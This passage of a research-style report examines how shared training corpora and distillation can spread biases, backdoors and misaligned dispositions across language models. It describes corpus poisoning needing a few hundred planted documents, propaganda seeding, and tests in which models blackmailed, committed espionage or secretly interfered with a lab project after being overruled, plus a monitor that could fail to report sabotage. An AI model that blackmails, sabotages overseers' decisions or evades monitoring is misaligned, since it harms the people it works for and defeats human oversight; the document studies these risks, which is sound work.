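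The second effect, logit-linear selection, doesn't require the teacher to write anything. It starts with an existing set of preference pairs and scores each pair by how much an instruction s, such as "You really love owls", would move the teacher toward the preferred answer r⁺ and away from the rejected answer r⁻:

w = log [P(r⁺ | s) / P(r⁻ | s)] − log [P(r⁺) / P(r⁻)]

If the two answers are normally equally likely and the instruction makes the preferred one four times as likely as the other, w = log 4, or about 1.39. Training uses only the pairs with the highest scores. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that pairs selected with a small Olmo 2 model strengthened the intended trait in four unrelated models, including a Llama and a Qwen. Developers who reuse a public preference dataset could therefore all pick up the same bias from it, even if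 no single pair looks suspicious.

Suppose Kimi K2.5 had a hidden trait, and Cursor and Thinking Machines fine-tuned Composer 2 and Inkling on filtered text that Kimi generated. Composer 2 is built on Kimi's weights, so it may already have the trait, and the filtered text could reinforce it. Inkling has its own base model, so a signal that depends on the details of Kimi's weights would mostly not transfer. Inkling could still learn whatever Kimi's answers convey through their meaning, including mistakes and a tendency to comply with certain harmful requests.

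It is less clear whether a tendency to behave well only during tests would transfer from one base model to another. Most of these experiments involve simple preferences in models with eight billion weights or fewer, and Feng and colleagues call the transfer of more complex behaviour an open question. A teacher's answers might show such a tendency only in situations the training prompts never include, which would make the tendency hard for a separately pretrained student to learn and hard for a filter to find.

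## What a shared corpus can pass on to every model

A shared corpus can affect many models whose developers have had no contact with each other, whereas distillation requires a teacher model. The cause might be text that an attacker planted, a false story that many sites repeat, or ordinary writing about how AI systems behave.

### Planted text

Anyone can try to influence a corpus made from the web by publishing web pages. An attacker might poison the corpus to create a backdoor, which leaves a model behaving normally until a particular phrase appears in its input. Researchers used to assume that this required control of a fixed share of the training text, which for a large model would mean an impractical number of pages.

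Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They found that about the same number of poisoned documents, a few hundred, was enough to create a backdoor at every size, even though the largest models had over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The attack worked with all three random seeds they used for each setting, so training a new model on the same poisoned corpus is no defence.

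The backdoor only made the models write gibberish, and more harmful behaviour might take more documents. In a related experiment, further training on clean text weakened a backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors survive realistic post-training, and they call earlier findings on this inconclusive.

An attacker can poison many models at once through a shared corpus, instead of having to poison each developer's corpus separately. Every affected model will then respond to the same trigger phrase. Benchmarks would not reveal the problem, because the models' errors on ordinary questions could be completely unrelated. A model and the separately trained model that monitors it could still both fail when given the attacker's phrase.

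Differences in filtering reduce this risk. Suppose an attack needs 200 documents and 1,000 planted pages enter the crawl. The attack fails against a developer who keeps 10% of pages, including about 100 planted ones, but succeeds against one who keeps 30%, including about 300. This assumes that planted pages are as likely as other pages to pass the filter. That assumption is weakest for public quality classifiers, which attackers can study and which developers are most likely to have in common.

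### The Pravda network

False claims can also spread without a trigger phrase. The Pravda network consists of about 150 sites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently to influence chatbots more than human readers.

Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) tested ten chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, for NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. Their report, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, found that the chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. The Decoder reports that the test used 15 false stories.

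Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, criticized the audit and got a much lower figure in their own test. They objected that NewsGuard did not publish its full prompts or scoring rules, used obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and did not separate answers that repeated a claim from answers that flagged it as disinformation. In their test, they put 13 prompts to four chatbots several times each, from Manchester and Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site, most of them with a warning about the claim or its source.

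Prompts about obscure details produced all 34 citations, and prompts about widely debunked stories produced none. Alyukov and colleagues therefore attribute the citations to data voids, subjects that reliable sources barely cover. A chatbot that searches the web for such a subject may find only the propaganda.

This explains the citations better than it explains the false answers. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, while nearly all the Pravda links came from Copilot. Only four of the 21 used a Pravda link as support. In the other 17, the claim could have come from another website or from pretraining, or the chatbot could have made it up. A model that learned a claim in pretraining has no page to cite, so counting links can't measure how many false claims came from pretraining.

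### Live search and pretraining

Pages that a chatbot finds by live search become part of its input but don't change its weights. Two chatbots can repeat the same false story because they found the same page, even if their pretraining corpora share no text.

More recent audits mostly concern this search route. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on subjects chosen because mainstream news does not cover them. Claude repeated contested or false Kremlin-aligned claims in 70% of its answers and Mistral in 71%. When Mistral repeated a claim, it stated the claim as fact 48% of the time, compared with 28% for Claude. One question was about Russia's supposed capture of a Ukrainian village in July 2026, which GDI says did not happen. That claim is probably too recent to have come from either model's pretraining data.

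GDI also gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the list, and for one answer with it. The number of answers that agreed with the false claim barely differed (10 in one condition and 13 in the other), perhaps because other sites carried the same stories.

The British think tank Demos examined 3,000 answers from five models about claims by a different Russian organization, which is under EU sanctions. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), about one in six answers supported the claims and 52% rebutted them. These figures don't measure how often models give false answers in general, because the auditors chose questions likely to cause errors.

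The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab searched Common Crawl for the network's pages. Its *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports that the archive had only 37 pages from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The chatbots in NewsGuard's March 2025 audit can therefore hardly have learned much from these pages through Common Crawl, but they could have learned some of the claims from the outlets that Pravda copies.

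Archived pages don't always reach a model. DFRLab gave the base version of Llama 3.1 405B the opening sentence of a 2023 article from the Russian state outlet RT. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times that year, and the model continued it almost word for word. The model did not do this for text from another Russian operation with nearly 10,000 archived pages, which Meta may have filtered out. Llama's training data ends in December 2023, so this test can't cover most of what Pravda has published. DFRLab predicts that the 40,000 pages will almost certainly skew later models, which is plausible but untested.

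Some developers now filter out such material. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose training data excludes domains under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network. Models trained without this filtering may learn claims that were not in TildeOpen's training data.

### State media in Chinese web text

The strongest evidence that slanted text has reached several developers' models through training concerns Chinese state media. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public corpus derived from Common Crawl. They found that 3.1 million documents (1.64%) shared long passages with articles that the Chinese government had scripted or approved, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention certain political leaders and institutions, the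 share ranged from 3% to 24%.

Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a filter that blocks a list of domains would miss most of them.

Waight and colleagues tested whether commercial models had learned this text by giving models from OpenAI and Anthropic the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of it. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases correctly, a rate at least as high as for phrases common in other Chinese web text. Both companies run their own crawlers, so the text may not have come through Common Crawl. It is on so many sites that separate crawls could easily collect the same passages.

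They then tested the effect of such text by continuing the pretraining of Llama 2 13B. After 6,400 government-scripted articles, its answers to Chinese questions about China were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Random Chinese web pages and other state-controlled articles on the same subjects had less effect.

Commercial models show a similar slant. GPT-3.5 answered the same questions in Chinese and in English, and human raters who saw both answers in one language found the answer originally given in Chinese more favourable to the government 75% of the time. For questions about other subjects, the figure was about 50%. Another language model also rated the Chinese answers from Claude and newer GPT models as more favourable. Ordinary Chinese writing that is favourable to the government could cause some of this slant, and Waight and colleagues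 accept that none of their studies is decisive on its own. They didn't measure whether two models make the same false statement when asked the same question.

### Text about AI

Web pages also contain a lot of writing about AI, including research on how models might deceive their developers and descriptions of films about murderous computers. A base model continuing a conversation with an AI assistant may draw on this writing to predict what the assistant does next.

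Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by pretraining four models with 6.9 billion weights each, mostly on text from DCLM. They left the text unchanged for the first model and removed most writing about AI for the second. For the other two, they added machine-written documents, about 1% of the total, about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems misbehaved in the documents for one model and behaved well in those for the other. They then gave each model thousands of scenarios and asked it to choose between two actions, such as whether or not to make a successor model secretly loyal to the current model's goals.

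One set of questions came from articles about AI safety, and the added documents covered the same scenarios. A second set, from textbooks, had no matching documents. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action.

| Pretraining text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unchanged | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
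| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

All four models then had the same post-training. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the first model chose the misaligned action on 34% of the article questions, compared with 9% for the model trained on documents about aligned AI. The model trained on extra documents about misaligned AI also did better than the first model, so a corpus full of stories about dangerous AI does not necessarily produce a worse finished model. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training may remove a bad behaviour more easily when the model has learned more about it.

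They trained each of the four models only once, arguing that training is fairly stable across seeds. But Chang and colleagues found that models trained separately with the same recipe can differ in how often they fail, so the rise from 45% to 51% could be due to chance. The drop to 9% is much too large for that to be likely. The two-option questions measure which action a model predicts for an AI assistant, and models this small can't carry out the complex plans the scenarios describe.

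The experiment shows that text about AI can change a model's choices, though it is only indirect evidence about released models. If developers all use similar web text, their base models may initially make similar predictions about how an AI behaves, but each developer's post-training then changes those predictions.

### Blackmail by models from several developers

In 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a report on tests of 16 models from several developers. Each model acted as an agent in a fictional company and faced an obstacle to its goals, such as a plan to shut it down. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints part of the report, in which Anthropic states that models from every major provider it tested showed some willingness to cause harm. The harmful actions included blackmail and corporate espionage, though Anthropic knew of no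 such case in real use at the time.

The models' shared behaviour could come from shared text, but there are other explanations. A capable model that is told to pursue a goal may work out that blackmail would help, whatever stories were in its training data. Developers also used similar post-training practices, and their safety examples may all have left out situations like these.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's later investigation of its own models, concludes that the main cause was a gap in safety training. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety examples were ordinary chats in which the model had no tools. When it became an agent in a dramatic scenario, it fell back on what pretraining had taught it to expect of an AI. One piece of evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in a sabotage test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than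 Claude.

Training models on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, and on stories about AI systems that behave well, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. This doesn't establish that web text caused the blackmail, since training on chats in which the assistant gives careful ethical advice also worked, and those chats are closer to post-training data than to web text.

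Kutasov and colleagues call science fiction the most likely source of the behaviour but don't trace it to particular documents. Anthropic made a stronger claim in public, saying that the original source was "internet text that portrays AI as evil" (Gulf News, *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*). Kutasov and colleagues also tested only Claude models, so it is still unclear why other companies' models behaved the same way.

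### Sharing a disposition, failing together and acting in concert

Two models share a disposition if both tend to misbehave in the same kind of situation. They fail together if they misbehave on the same inputs at the same time. They coordinate if each chooses its actions based on what the other is doing or will probably do. The Agentic Misalignment tests are evidence only of a shared disposition.

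*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models in a scenario where an AI laboratory plans to remove another model's ability to describe its own states. The tested model has already objected, and the project leader has overruled it. The tested model can go along with the plan, refuse, interfere and tell the team, or interfere secretly. The paper's table covers one model from each of six developers, each run 20 times.

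| Model | Interfered secretly | Interfered and told the team |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 | 8 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 | 10 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0 | 3 |

Models from all six developers interfered openly, but almost all the secret sabotage came from one model. Gemini 3.5 Flash never sabotaged the project secretly, so even two models from one company can differ on this. Lynch and colleagues warn against using the numbers to rank the models, because they developed the scenario by trying versions on a few models, especially Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test.

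DeepSeek V4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each interfered in eight of 20 runs of one scenario. Equal rates in a single scenario don't show whether the same situations would lead both models to interfere, and so whether one could check the other. Finding out would require comparing the models' rates across many scenarios. Chang and colleagues made this kind of comparison in their jailbreak experiments and found strong correlations for refusals.

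These tests also don't measure whether models cooperate. A model that interferes to protect another model might be more willing to cooperate with it, but each run tested one model acting alone. Models with the same disposition could still do much the same damage without cooperating. For example, a monitor that shares a saboteur's objection to a project could fail to report the sabotage, even if the two models had never made a plan.

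### One correction for many models

A shared corpus can also spread improvements. DFRLab argues that auditing archives such as Common Crawl would keep harmful material out of later models, particularly those from small developers that can't afford much filtering of their own. Tice and colleagues have released their documents about aligned AI for other developers to use. Adding these documents only in the last 1% of base-model training worked nearly as well as adding them throughout. After post-training, models made misaligned choices 15% of the time when the documents were added late and 13% when they were added throughout. Adding the documents also lowered average scores on seven tests of ability by two to four percentage points.

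Two models that share corrective training data can fail together less often than two uncorrected models whose errors are independent. Tice and colleagues' first base model chose the misaligned action on 45% of questions. Two such models would both choose it on 20% of questions if their choices were independent. Two models trained with the documents about aligned AI would both choose it on at most 9%, even if they were wrong on exactly the same questions. With the rates after post-training, the difference is smaller, at 12% compared with at most 9%.

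Corrections to an archive take time to have an effect, because developers keep old copies and released models keep their weights. Further training weakened the backdoor in one experiment by Souly and colleagues and greatly reduced blackmail in experiments by Kutasov and colleagues, so DFRLab's claim that only a full retraining can remove harmful content from a model is too pessimistic.

Someone also has to notice a problem before it can be corrected. If nobody knows about a planted phrase, it can stay in the corpus and affect every model trained on that text. When the phrase appears in an input, a model trained on different text has the best chance of responding normally.
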